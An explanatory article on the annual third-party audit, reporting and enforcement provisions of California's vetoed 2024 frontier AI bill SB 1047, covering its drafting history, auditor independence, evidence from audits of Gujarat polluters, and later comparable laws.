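# The audit, reporting and penalty provisions of California's vetoed AI safety bill, SB 1047

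## What SB 1047 required and whom it covered

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill to regulate the companies that train the most expensive artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it. Both houses of the Legislature approved the final text in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required these developers to plan against catastrophic harm, hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The state Attorney General could have sued them for violations.

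In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text sent to the Governor, the California Legislature warned that future AI without proper human control might help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, or weapons for cyberattack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, opens with a statement by current and former employees of AI companies, who listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction.

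### Passage and veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* reproduces the official history, which records three floor votes. The Senate passed an early version by 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September.

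Sources differ on the Assembly vote. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office on the day of the vote, gives the count as 49 to 15. The bill's official history, which cites a page of the Assembly's journal, gives 48 to 16, as does IRIS Merlin, a European legal database. The journal count is more reliable.

Legislators amended the bill ten times. The successive official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that the August changes substantially altered the audit and reporting provisions, so a summary written in July 2024 describes a rather different bill. An earlier version would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to review developers' yearly certifications, which company officers would have signed under penalty of perjury. The August amendments removed the Division, replaced the certification with a statement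 of compliance to the Attorney General, and moved the first audits up from 2028 to 2026.

### Covered models and their developers

The bill applied to "covered models", and a model could become one in two ways. The first was through initial training, in which a computer adjusts the model's numerical parameters (its weights) using large amounts of data. A model was covered if this training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power for it cost more than $100 million. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training.

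Someone could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data) with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

A model had to meet both the compute test and the cost test to be covered, and which test was harder to meet depended on the price of computing. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price fell to 50 cents, a developer could use up to 2×10^26 operations without exceeding the cost threshold. Falling prices would therefore have exempted some new models trained with as much compute as models covered earlier.

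The bill required California's existing Government Operations Agency to set both compute thresholds by regulation from 1 January 2027 and revisit them every year. If the agency missed that date, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted. It could not change the dollar amounts, which were set in the statute and would have risen with inflation. The agency could therefore have narrowed the bill's coverage without limit by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would have added only models that cost more than $100 million to train, leaving out small, cheap models however dangerous they proved.

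Most of the duties fell on the "developer", the person or company that performed the initial training or the large-scale fine-tuning. The definition covered private persons and organisations wherever they were based, but not government bodies. If one company trained a covered model and released the weights, and a second company spent $15 million and 4×10^25 operations fine-tuning them, the second company would become the developer of a new covered model, with the full set of obligations. A company that only built a product on the first model would not become a developer.

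Several of the original developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The term also included fine-tuned copies made with no more than 3×10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $5 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters may not have intended this, and the bill directed courts to construe it liberally. The gap also mattered less because harm done with such a copy could still count as harm that the original model had "materially enabled".

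### Critical harm

Nearly every duty in the bill referred to "critical harm", which a covered model or a derivative had to cause or materially enable. The California Legislature listed four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
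- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill excluded three kinds of harm from its list of critical harms. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, such as the contents of a chemistry textbook. The second was harm involving a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do the damage. The third was harm with no causal link to the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model.

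The bill defines neither "mass casualties" nor "materially enabled." The second phrase would probably have been harder to apply, because a model can help with just one step of a long project, and someone would have had to decide how much help counts as material.

### Reasonable care

The bill's general standard required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, not to guarantee that such harm would never happen. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of an early version that the state's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". That rule applies once someone has been injured, but under SB 1047 a developer could breach its duty while its model was still in training, even if nobody had been harmed.

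The Legislature left reasonable care undefined and gave courts four considerations, each "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol, its written plan for managing the risk of critical harm;
- how faithfully the developer had followed that plan;
- how the plan and its execution compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- the rigour with which the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

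The standard was partly relative because it compared a developer with other developers. A company would have looked better in court if its rivals had all written thin protocols than if they had written careful ones, although a court could still have found the whole industry's practice inadequate.

### The duties an auditor would have checked

The bill's substantive duties were in Section 22603, which it would have added to the state's Business and Professions Code. The audit would have checked compliance with that section. Separate sections would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and would have protected whistleblowers.

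Before training began, the developer had to put reasonable cybersecurity in place to stop outsiders from stealing, misusing or unsafely modifying the model. The standard took account of "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for highly skilled and well-funded attackers. The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, halting the training and every copy and derivative under its control. The definition of a full shutdown did not cover copies that other people had already downloaded, such as copies of models with openly released weights.

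The safety and security protocol was the bill's central requirement. It had to set out protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if they worked, identify a testing procedure, explain how the tests allowed for later modifications, and describe the conditions for shutting the model down. Its requirements had to be stated objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell easily whether the developer had followed them. Senior staff were responsible for carrying out the protocol as written. The developer had to review it yearly and publish a redacted copy.

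More duties applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. They therefore covered much internal use, such as having an unreleased model write the developer's own software. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of the tests detailed enough for third parties to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

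The bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model or derivative, or putting it to such use, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This provision did not include the words "reasonable care". On a strict reading, a developer that had followed every procedure would still have violated it by releasing a model whose risk was in fact unreasonable.

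The section also required developers to submit a yearly statement of compliance and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. There was one exception, for requirements that strictly conflicted with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government.

### Three public bodies

The bill named only the Attorney General, California's chief law officer, to enforce developers' duties. Developers had to send that office redacted copies of their protocols and audit reports, along with compliance statements and incident notices. The office could also demand the unredacted protocol and the full audit report, and it could sue over a violation. Developers did not need a license or permission from the office to begin training a model or to release a product.

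The Government Operations Agency was responsible for rule-making. Besides rules on the compute thresholds, it had to issue two things by 1 January 2027 and every year after that: guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, and binding requirements for audits. Both had to be consistent with what two federal bodies, the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had issued.

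The Board of Frontier Models, a new nine-member body within the agency, would have to approve all of these regulations and guidance documents before they could take effect. The Governor would appoint five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint the other two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would presumably have kept employees of the large developers out of the industry seat.

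The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) describes the board as a state entity "to oversee the development of these models", but the enrolled text gave it a narrower role. The board could approve or block the agency's rules, but it had no power to inspect a developer, judge a particular model or bring a case.

### Compliance audits and model evaluations

People often use "AI audit" for two different exercises, and SB 1047 included both. A model evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can guide an untrained person through the steps of making a nerve agent. The bill required the developer to do this evaluation as part of its assessment before release.

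A compliance audit checks the developer's conduct. For the same nerve-agent test, the auditor would check whether the protocol had called for it, whether staff had run it as written, whether the records would let an outsider repeat it, and what the company did about the result. The audit and the test can easily give different results. A developer complies with the bill if its careful tests reveal a dangerous model and it then keeps that model secure and unreleased, but it violates the bill if it skips the required tests and releases a model that turns out to be harmless.

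An auditor could verify much of Section 22603 from documents and interviews, partly because the bill required protocols to be specific enough for a third party to check. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was harder to verify because the auditor needed some view of how dangerous the model was. The enrolled text does not specify whether the auditor could rely on the developer's own test results for this or needed fresh testing.

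### From the duties to the courtroom

In an ordinary year, the developer would have carried out its protocol and its other duties under Section 22603. The auditor would then have examined that conduct and signed a report identifying any violations. The developer would have had to publish the report with permitted redactions and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General, who could have requested the full text and decided whether to sue. A judge or jury would have decided whether the developer had broken the law. Remedies would have included court orders, damages and, for violations that caused harm or threatened public safety, civil penalties based on the cost of the model's training compute.

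Publishing an audit report did not automatically trigger enforcement. The auditor could not fine a developer or stop a release, and the Attorney General did not have to act on an adverse report. The Attorney General could also sue without an adverse audit finding, based on an incident notice or an employee's disclosure. The bill did not make the auditor's conclusions binding on a court, so a developer with a clean report could still have lost its case.

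## What the annual audit had to examine and report

Under subdivision (e) of Section 22603, each developer of a covered model would have had to retain a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026 for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". The rest of the section had no delayed start, so under California's usual rule for new statutes it would have applied from 1 January 2025. Developers would therefore have had about a year to prepare for audits.

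The subdivision did not set a deadline for finishing an audit or define the period it had to cover. A developer that hired its first auditor in December 2026 would apparently have complied for that year, even if the report came out the following summer. It is also unclear whether the first audit would have had to cover 2025.

The audit requirement covered even models that a company kept for its own researchers. A developer had to submit the yearly statement of compliance only while the model, or a derivative the developer controlled, was in commercial or public use or available for such use. The audit subdivision had no such limit. Read literally, it would have required audits even from a company that had withdrawn its only covered model years earlier, although a court would probably have resisted that result.

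### Access to unredacted material

The bill gave the auditor a right to see any unredacted materials the audit required. An auditor with only the public copy of a developer's safety and security protocol could not have checked whether staff had followed the redacted passages.

Access also let the auditor check the redactions. The section required developers to limit redactions of their protocols to those reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, expected audits to help ensure that companies used redactions appropriately.

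The bill did not define "materials". The word clearly covers documents such as protocols, test logs and internal memos, but it is less clear whether it covers the model itself. An auditor who wanted to repeat a test would have had to query the model, perhaps in a version without its safeguards. A developer could have argued that "materials" excludes the model, because a model is not something one redacts. The auditor could have replied that nobody can judge an assessment of a model without trying the model. The bill gave no one the job of settling such a dispute during the audit. The auditor would have had some leverage, because the access clause was part of Section 22603 and the report could have recorded a wrongful refusal as a violation.

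### The four parts of the report

The first part of the audit report was a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply. It would probably have been the longest part, because it covered every requirement in the section, including those the developer had met.

The second part listed "any identified instances of noncompliance", along with any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes. The report had to include every identified instance, however minor, from an incident notice sent an hour late to a skipped weapons test. The recommendations were about how the company ensured compliance, so the auditor had no duty to advise on the model itself, for example by recommending its withdrawal. The developer did not have to accept the recommendations, but ignoring them could have counted against it later, because a court deciding whether it had taken reasonable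 care would have considered how rigorously it managed its risks.

The third part of the report assessed the developer's internal controls, the arrangements a company uses to make sure its own people follow the rules. Section 22603 required a developer to designate senior personnel to be responsible for compliance, but the auditor had to assess both their "designation and empowerment". If a developer put a vice-president in charge of the protocol but the product team could release a model over her objection, the developer would arguably have met the requirement to designate someone. The auditor would still have had to consider whether she had enough authority to do the job, and could have criticised the arrangement without finding a violation.

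The fourth part was the lead auditor's signature, which made a particular person answerable for the findings. It was to certify "the results of the auditor", presumably a slip for "the results of the audit".

Under SB 1047, an auditor could have listed violations, made recommendations and signed the report without concluding whether the developer had complied overall. A financial auditor, by contrast, normally ends with an opinion on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances.

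### What "this section" included

The annual audit would have covered compliance with "this section", whose requirements ranged from cybersecurity protections before training to notices due within 72 hours of a safety incident. The section also contained the audit requirements themselves, so an auditor hired in 2027 would have checked whether the developer had published the 2026 audit report and kept a full copy.

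The audit would have covered only one section of the bill, which did not include the rules for operators of computing clusters, the whistleblower protections, or a ban on certain false or misleading statements about the protocol. A developer that ran its own cluster would therefore not have had that side of its business audited.

The audit could still have covered the whistleblower duties indirectly. A developer's protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would meet its obligations under the whole chapter, and the developer then had to follow the protocol. One of those obligations was to give employees an anonymous way to report violations internally. If the protocol described a reporting line and the company never set one up, the company would have violated Section 22603 by failing to implement its protocol.

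### A duty that documents can settle

An auditor could check some requirements by comparing dates and files. The bill gave a developer 30 days after a material change to its protocol to publish an updated redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General, and required it to keep dated records of every revision. Suppose a developer drops one of its two tests of whether its model could help with biological weapons on 3 March 2026, and posts the revised protocol on 20 April. The auditor would compare the date in the developer's records with the date of publication and report that the developer was 18 days late.

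Even this example requires a small judgement, because the deadline applied only to material changes, which would surely include dropping a test but not correcting a misspelt name.

### A duty that turns on reasonable care

Before release, the developer also had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm. Suppose its tests show that a model can give useful help with one difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The developer adds a filter, tests it on 100 harmful requests, finds that it blocks 97, and releases the model.

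The auditor could establish all of those facts from the test records. Whether they amount to reasonable care is a legal question, and the 97 per cent figure is not enough to decide it. If every attempt had the same independent 3 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 78 per cent chance of getting past the filter at least once. But the three answers that got through may have been too vague to use, or the developer may also have been suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests.

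The auditor could have started with the bill's four considerations for judging reasonable care, although the Legislature wrote them for courts. Three concern the developer's own planning and conduct, which the auditor could have examined directly. The other is a comparison with other developers. The auditor could have used the protocols that rivals published for this, but redactions might well have removed details such as how often a filter fails.

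The auditor would then have had to decide where to put the filter in the report. Listing it as noncompliance would have meant accusing the client of breaking the law on a point where a judge might disagree. Describing the test results in the first part, without finding a violation, would have been safer for the auditor but given the reader less guidance. The bill allowed either choice and did not specify how confident auditors had to be before reporting a violation, although the Government Operations Agency could have covered this in its audit rules.

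### Whether the audit would have checked only paperwork

One possible objection is that a compliance audit examines paperwork rather than the model, which is the source of the danger. A developer might write an undemanding protocol, follow it exactly and keep perfect records. An auditor who only compared the company's conduct with its protocol would then report no problems, however dangerous the model was.

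SB 1047 required more than that comparison, because an undemanding protocol would itself have violated the bill. The protocol's protections had to be good enough to meet the developer's duty of reasonable care. Its testing procedure had to be a reasonably careful way to find out whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and its safeguards had to be appropriate. An auditor who doubted a test result could have given the records to a specialist laboratory and asked it to repeat the test, if the developer gave access to the model.

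The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have expected auditors to examine the substance of developers' risk assessments. In June 2024 it described those assessments as "subject to third party auditing", although it was discussing an earlier form of the audit.

The objection is stronger when applied to how thorough the audit had to be. The enrolled text allowed an auditor to repeat a test but did not require it. An auditor who only read the records and found the method sensible would probably have satisfied the bill. The audit was also annual and not tied to a model's release. A developer could have released a model in February and brought in the auditor in November, after the public had been using the model for nine months.

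An audit of this kind is much better at catching a company that skips known precautions than at discovering dangers nobody has looked for, and better auditing could not have removed that limit. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that no developer has thought to test for. Its developer may have taken reasonable care, with a protocol as good as any in the industry, and an auditor could correctly report that it had. The release might still have broken the ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk, but the auditor would have had no evidence of it.

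### How the audit duty changed during 2024

The bill-tracking service LegiScan, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists twelve versions of SB 1047, from its introduction in February to the enrolled text of 3 September. Amendments in June made the outside audit compulsory, and amendments in July made it annual. By late August, the bill also gave the audit an earlier start date.

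| Version | Outside audit | First required |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | At the developer's discretion, as part of implementing its protocol | No date |
| 20 June | A certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before use or release | 1 January 2028 |
| 3 July | An annual independent audit with a four-part report | 1 January 2028 |
| 22 August and enrolled | The annual audit, with a right of access, binding rules and a published report | 1 January 2026 |

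The 5 June version of the bill listed audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", among the ways a developer should make sure its staff followed the protocol. The developer could decide whether a third party was appropriate. The proposed Frontier Model Division would have accredited auditors, but the accreditation scheme was optional.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made outside auditing mandatory in the amendments it proposed for its 18 June hearing. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available, so an auditor could in effect have stopped a release by refusing the certificate. The committee noted that accreditation would also give the state considerable influence, since the Division's new responsibilities would let it decide how strictly to enforce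 compliance.

That arrangement lasted about two weeks. The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) deleted the certificate and introduced the annual audit. Developers would no longer have needed a favourable result, as they did under the June text, but only to have an audit. A developer would have had to attach its latest audit report to the yearly certification it sent to the Frontier Model Division. The state would therefore have received an unfavourable report, but the report would not by itself have kept a model off the market. The July amendments also removed accreditation, leaving the Division to issue guidance on best practices for audits.

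The July version already contained the four parts of the report, and the enrolled bill repeated them word for word, including the reference to "the results of the auditor".

The August amendments mostly changed the rules surrounding the audit. Unlike the July text, the enrolled text included a clause giving the auditor access to unredacted materials. It also replaced the Division's guidance with binding regulations from the Government Operations Agency and would have required developers to publish their audit reports with permitted redactions.

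The California Legislature had also moved the start date for audits up to 2026 by the 22 August version of the bill. Calvin's overview of the August amendments covers the binding rules, the public reports and the new penalties for auditors who lie, but does not mention the earlier start, so a reader who relied on it could easily have still expected audits to begin in 2028.

Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought civil penalties for violations from 1 January 2026, two years before the first audit. The August text moved the start of audits to that same date. But the agency's binding audit rules were not due until 1 January 2027, so the first round of audits could have taken place without them.

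### How the August amendments changed what the auditor would check

The August amendments changed both the audit and the duties the auditor would check. The July version of the bill required a developer's protocol to identify specific tests and the results that would provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk. An auditor could have compared the actual results with those the developer had named in advance. For example, if the protocol required a model to fail at least 95 of 100 weapons tasks and it failed only 80, the auditor would have had an objective discrepancy to report.

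The enrolled bill replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. It also required the protocol to identify a testing procedure, without having to specify results. The developer had to record the particular tests and their results before release. Calvin defended this change by arguing that testing can be iterative and that developers might not be able to specify every test before training. That is a fair point about research on new systems, where one surprising result often suggests the next test.

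The amendment gave the auditor a fuller record of what the developer had done, but it no longer guaranteed that a pass mark would be set before anyone saw the results. This would have made it easier for a developer to see a worrying score and then argue that it was acceptable. Developers could still put pass marks in their protocols, but they would then have had to meet them, because the bill required them to implement their protocols as written. The bill therefore made it slightly riskier to write a precise protocol, although a court could have counted vagueness against a developer when considering the protocol's quality.

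Another amendment brought more of a company's internal activity into the audit. The July version of the bill banned developers from using a model "commercially or publicly", or making it available for such use, if it posed an unreasonable risk. The enrolled version also banned much internal use of such models, so an auditor would have had to examine how the company's own staff used models it had not released.

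### The audit in SB 53 and in Illinois

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill focused on transparency, which Newsom signed that September. Drafts from the summer of 2025 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, four years later than under the enrolled SB 1047. The Legislature removed this requirement in early September, shortly before it passed the bill. The enacted law does not give a reason, but technology companies had argued in earlier debates that compulsory outside audits were too burdensome, and their opposition probably explains the change. SB 53 still requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but not to hire an auditor to check their compliance.

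Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the same start year as in SB 1047's June and July drafts. SB 1047 set no threshold for company size, so a start-up that spent $101 million on computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would have faced the same audit requirement as Google.

The Illinois law also uses a different test, "substantial compliance", which in law generally means meeting the essential requirements of a rule despite minor departures from it. The developer that published its revised protocol 18 days late had committed an instance of noncompliance under SB 1047, and an auditor who noticed it had to report it. An auditor applying a substantial-compliance test could reasonably conclude that the same developer had passed.

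A test of substantial compliance requires an overall judgement, which SB 1047 did not. The public can understand such a judgement more easily than a list of lapses. The test also gives the auditor more discretion, because the auditor must decide how many departures, and how serious, a developer can accumulate before it is no longer in substantial compliance.

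## Who could act as auditor, and by what standards

Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had to decide whether a weak safeguard fell short of reasonable care, and whether to report that a paying client had broken the law. Both decisions require technical skill and some protection from the client. The bill left requirements for that skill and protection largely to regulations the state had not yet written. The enrolled text required only that the auditor be a third party, that the audit be "independent", and that the auditor follow "best practices for auditors".

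### What the statute left open

The third-party requirement would have ruled out the developer's own staff and presumably its subsidiaries. The word "independent" was harder to apply. A consultancy might, for example, help a developer write its safety and security protocol in January and audit the company against it in November. The consultancy would then be checking its own work, which accountants' professional rules forbid. A court might have held that this breached best practices for auditors, but the bill did not specify whose practices it meant. Accountants, cybersecurity assessors and factory inspectors follow different audit rules, and AI auditors had no established code.

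SB 1047 would not have required auditors to hold a licence, set a conflict-of-interest test, or limited how many years a developer could keep the same auditor. Federal law is much stricter about the auditors of publicly traded companies. The lead partner on an audit must step aside after five years, the audit firm may not sell the client certain other services, and a committee of the board, not management, hires the firm.

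The developer would have chosen its auditor and presumably paid it, since the bill required the developer to "annually retain" an auditor and did not mention payment. It could have replaced a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, or perhaps even in the middle of an audit, without telling the Attorney General why. The developer would have had to publish the auditor's report, but if it disliked the draft findings, it could apparently have dismissed the auditor before the report was signed.

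The small market would have added to the pressure on auditors, because only a handful of companies were likely to train models costing more than $100 million in the first few years. A specialist audit firm might have had three clients paying similar fees, and would have lost a third of its income if one left.

### Binding rules from the Government Operations Agency

The Government Operations Agency was supposed to supply the missing detail by issuing binding rules every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. This mandate was broad enough for the agency to set minimum qualifications, a conflict-of-interest test and a limit on an auditor's years with one client. The agency probably could not have assigned auditors to developers, because the bill required developers to retain them, but it might have been able to make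 developers choose from an approved list.

The agency would have had to consider existing legal and professional standards and consult academics, companies, government bodies and the open-source community. Its rules would also have had to be consistent, "at a minimum", with guidance from the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so California could have gone further than the federal guidance but not contradicted it. At first, that guidance would have done little to define the rules for auditors, because it was then mainly advice to developers. The federal government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but a court would presumably have treated the renamed body as the one the Legislature meant.

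Developers would have had to start hiring auditors in 2026, a year before the rules were due. The agency could hardly have issued the rules in time, because it needed the approval of the Board of Frontier Models, which would have had no members until 1 January 2026. California agencies must also normally give the public at least 45 days to comment on a proposed regulation. For most or all of 2026, auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow.

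The gap could also have lasted longer than a year. The bill had a fallback in case the compute thresholds were late but none for late audit rules, so auditors would have continued with best practices alone. It also had no transitional provision, so an auditor who started work in December 2026 might have had to finish under rules that did not exist at the start.

A year without rules would have let the agency read the first published reports, see where auditors disagreed, and write rules for problems that had come up. But those first reports would have been hard to compare, and developers would have picked their auditors before any detailed rules on independence applied.

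### A reference to the wrong subdivision

Even after the agency issued its audit rules, a drafting error would have given an uncooperative auditor an argument against having to follow them. Section 22603(e)(2) required auditors to follow regulations issued under "subdivision (d) of Section 11547.6", but that subdivision covers the compute thresholds, so read literally, the requirement had nothing to do with auditing. The audit rules are in subdivision (e). The drafters probably renumbered one section without correcting the other.

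A California court would very probably have corrected the mistake when interpreting the paragraph, because a literal reading makes the paragraph pointless and courts try to avoid such readings. Subdivision (e) of Section 11547.6 correctly refers to audits under Section 22603(e) and describes its own requirements as "binding". The provision on fines for auditors covers violations of regulations under Section 11547.6 as a whole, so the wrong letter does not affect it. The bill also directed courts to construe it liberally.

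California's courts have corrected drafting errors when much more was at stake. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the state's Supreme Court read "and" as "or" in a voter-approved definition of legal insanity, because the literal wording would have revived a test courts had long abandoned.

An auditor facing a fine could have argued that the statute did not give fair notice of which rules applied, and courts tend to read penalties narrowly when the wording is unclear. But an auditor who looked up subdivision (d) would have seen the error at once and found the right rules just below it. The Legislature would also have had more than two years to correct the letter before the rules were due.

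### Evidence on auditors paid by the companies they check

The strongest evidence about this arrangement comes from factory pollution in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the usual one.

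In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests fabrication more than carelessness. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants in that group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants.

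Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found a similar pattern in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), which covers nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply other companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had visited the factory before, which is an argument for rotating auditors. The study was observational, so other differences between the factories may explain part of the pattern.

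The comparison with AI is limited because nobody can measure reasonable care the way an auditor in Gujarat measured a quantity against a legal limit. Someone else could repeat the Gujarat measurement and catch a lie. But if one auditor called a weak safeguard adequate and a second disagreed, the second could not easily prove that the first had been dishonest. Leniency would therefore have been harder to detect under SB 1047, except where documents could show whether a developer had met a duty.

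In other respects, an AI auditor would have had stronger reasons to be honest. The Gujarat auditors did cheap, routine work that few outsiders ever saw. Under SB 1047, a named person would have signed a report that journalists, rivals and the company's own employees could read in redacted form, and an auditor who knowingly lied would have risked a fine. A large audit firm would also have had a reputation to protect. That is some reassurance, but the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had one too when it audited Enron, and it collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light.

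The Gujarat trial tested its changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. California would have found repeat checks easier to copy than random assignment. With perhaps ten audits a year, the agency could have re-examined part of every one. Random assignment requires a pool of more or less interchangeable auditors, and developers would have resisted opening secret material to a firm they had not chosen. Licensing auditors might not have achieved much on its own, since Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's approval.

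### The argument over missing standards

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 argued that experts had not yet agreed on how to measure the dangers it addressed. BSA (2024), a software trade association, told the Assembly in June that technical standards for AI were "nascent". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee, made the point more forcefully in a 7 August letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety "is still in its infancy" and that its standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped", in a passage reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. At the end of August, SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, asked Newsom to veto the bill and denied that "standards exist to measure the risk of malicious activity, misuse, and error" in frontier models.

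These objections concerned how to test models, not a shortage of auditors. BSA wrote its letter before the Legislature made outside audits mandatory. Even in late August, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which several business groups joined, attacked the bill's liability rules, shutdown requirement and checks on cloud customers without mentioning audits.

The shortage of auditors became a prominent complaint in 2025, in letters about other bills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing on a bill to register AI auditors, quotes a letter of concern from BSA, which said the field lacked comprehensive audit standards, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct, and sufficient resources. In August, BSA objected that SB 53 "prematurely relies on third-party audits". The California Chamber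 of Commerce and three technology groups later called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the committee's *SB 813* (2026).

The missing standards would have mattered little for duties that an auditor could check from dates and files, but much more for judging whether a testing procedure was good enough or a risk was unreasonable.

*Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from supporters of SB 1047 to Lofgren and her colleagues, pointed out that developers did not have to follow NIST's guidance and that NIST had issued some in July 2024. It was right that developers only had to "consider" the guidance. The reply is weaker on audits, because the state agency's binding rules had to be consistent with federal guidance, and the July document was a draft about how developers should manage risk.

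A more ambitious reply, made by staff of the Assembly committee in their April 2025 analysis, is that a mandate creates both the auditors and the standards. They said many existing AI audit firms emerged because of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools, and they expected more firms to appear as audits became common. They added that developers who test their own systems also lack agreed standards.

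The New York example shows that compulsory audits can attract firms to a field, but those audits are much simpler. They mainly compare how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes and races. Far fewer people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and many of them work for the companies an auditor would examine.

The history of financial auditing also supports the reply, but it gives reason for caution. Federal laws of 1933 and 1934 led to compulsory audits for American companies with publicly traded shares, and this mandate helped produce better standards. However, accountants did not make it standard practice to check that a client's inventory physically existed until 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to have reported millions of dollars' worth of fictitious goods.

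If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, auditors would have had only 15 months to hire specialists and agree on methods before the first audit year began.

### The profession in 2026

The field has developed since then but is still small. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, which are the procedures a company uses to govern its AI. The requirements are general and do not specify how to judge a risk of mass casualties.

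In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues defined four levels of assurance for audits of the largest developers. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. They argued that a rigorous audit needs deep and secure access to non-public information. SB 1047 would have given auditors a right to unredacted materials, but its yearly audit would have been closer to the bottom of this scale than the top.

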